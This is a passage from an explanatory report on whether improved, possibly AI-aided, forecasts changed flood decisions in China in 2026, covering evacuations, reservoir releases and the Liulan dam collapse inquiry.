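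### Did better forecasts change decisions in 2026?

The clearest case of an evacuation was in Mabian, a mountainous county in Sichuan. At 4 pm on 10 July, a rain radar detected a band of heavy rain moving towards the county, and new storm clouds then formed. The ministry issued warnings, provincial officials called lower-level officials on duty, and the county sent out 120 evacuation messages. People's Daily reports that 4,814 people moved in time. The radar detected the rain several hours before dark, but the article does not say how many of the evacuees' homes flooded or whether AI made the warning earlier.

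Forecasts also changed how operators ran reservoirs. The remains of Typhoon Noul brought extreme rain to Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, from 30 July to 1 August. The province then took control of all 792 of its reservoirs, used short-range rain forecasts to plan releases for each one, and brought in pumps and siphons where the outlets were too small. No dam failed, according to provincial officials quoted by Xinhua, but the central control and extra pumps may have mattered as much as the forecasts.

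In Ningbo, several reservoirs released water before Typhoon Dolphin on nearly a day's notice, 凤凰网 reports. The storm brought the city an average of 379 mm of rain, a record for a typhoon there. By 5 pm on 10 August, the 34 reservoirs held 934 million m³, or 84% of their permitted storage. They had therefore taken in much of the flood and eased the earlier water shortage. Dry weather had already left them low before the storm, which provided some of the room. The city has not published how much water it released early or how high the rivers would have risen without those releases.

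Other reports give a lead time but not the decision that followed. A system in Anhui predicted a flood peak on the Pi River 18 hours ahead. Before Bavi's floods, the ministry's forecasters predicted three days ahead that the Huifa River in the north-east would rise above its safe level. During Maysak, officials in the Xijiang basin, which includes much of Guangxi, prepared more than 100 operating plans and issued 32 orders. The orders are stronger evidence of action than the number of plans, since software can produce plans that nobody uses.

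### The Liulan dam

The Liulan reservoir in Guangxi failed on 6 July, when the region was already under a second-level rainstorm warning and a second-level emergency response. Over the previous day, 65 rivers had risen above their warning levels. The authorities moved to the highest response level only after the dam broke that morning, according to Global Times' *Flood response upgrades to top level amid reservoir breach* (2026).

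Villagers said officials told them at 8 am that the Liulan reservoir would release water, and that the dam collapsed soon after 9, according to a headline on 凤凰网. Officials had previously called Liulan a problem reservoir, according to the same headline. If the villagers' account is correct, people had little more than an hour to leave, and they were warned of a release rather than a collapse. Someone who expects only a rise in the river might move a car to higher ground and stay at home.

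The ministry's policy is that reservoirs with known defects should in principle stay empty during the main flood season. If Liulan was officially listed as defective, keeping it empty would have reduced the danger without any forecast. It is less clear whether the forecast was good. A regional warning of heavy rain does not show that anyone had predicted how much would fall in Liulan's catchment, or that the operators could have released the water in time.

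The State Council set up an inquiry into the causes of the Liulan dam collapse, the preparations for it and the emergency response, according to 新华社's *国务院成立广西南宁横州市六蓝水库“7·6”溃坝灾害调查评估组* (2026). In late July, Liu's *China turns to public for help in deadly dam collapse probe* (2026) reported at least 26 known deaths; Xinhua's later figure of 107 covers both Liulan and Yunbiao. The inquiry includes the weather service, the water ministry and the Guangxi government, all of which had responsibilities before the dam failed. To distinguish forecasting failures from response failures, it would need to publish the rain forecasts for the catchment, the reservoir's water levels, the gate records and the time of each warning.
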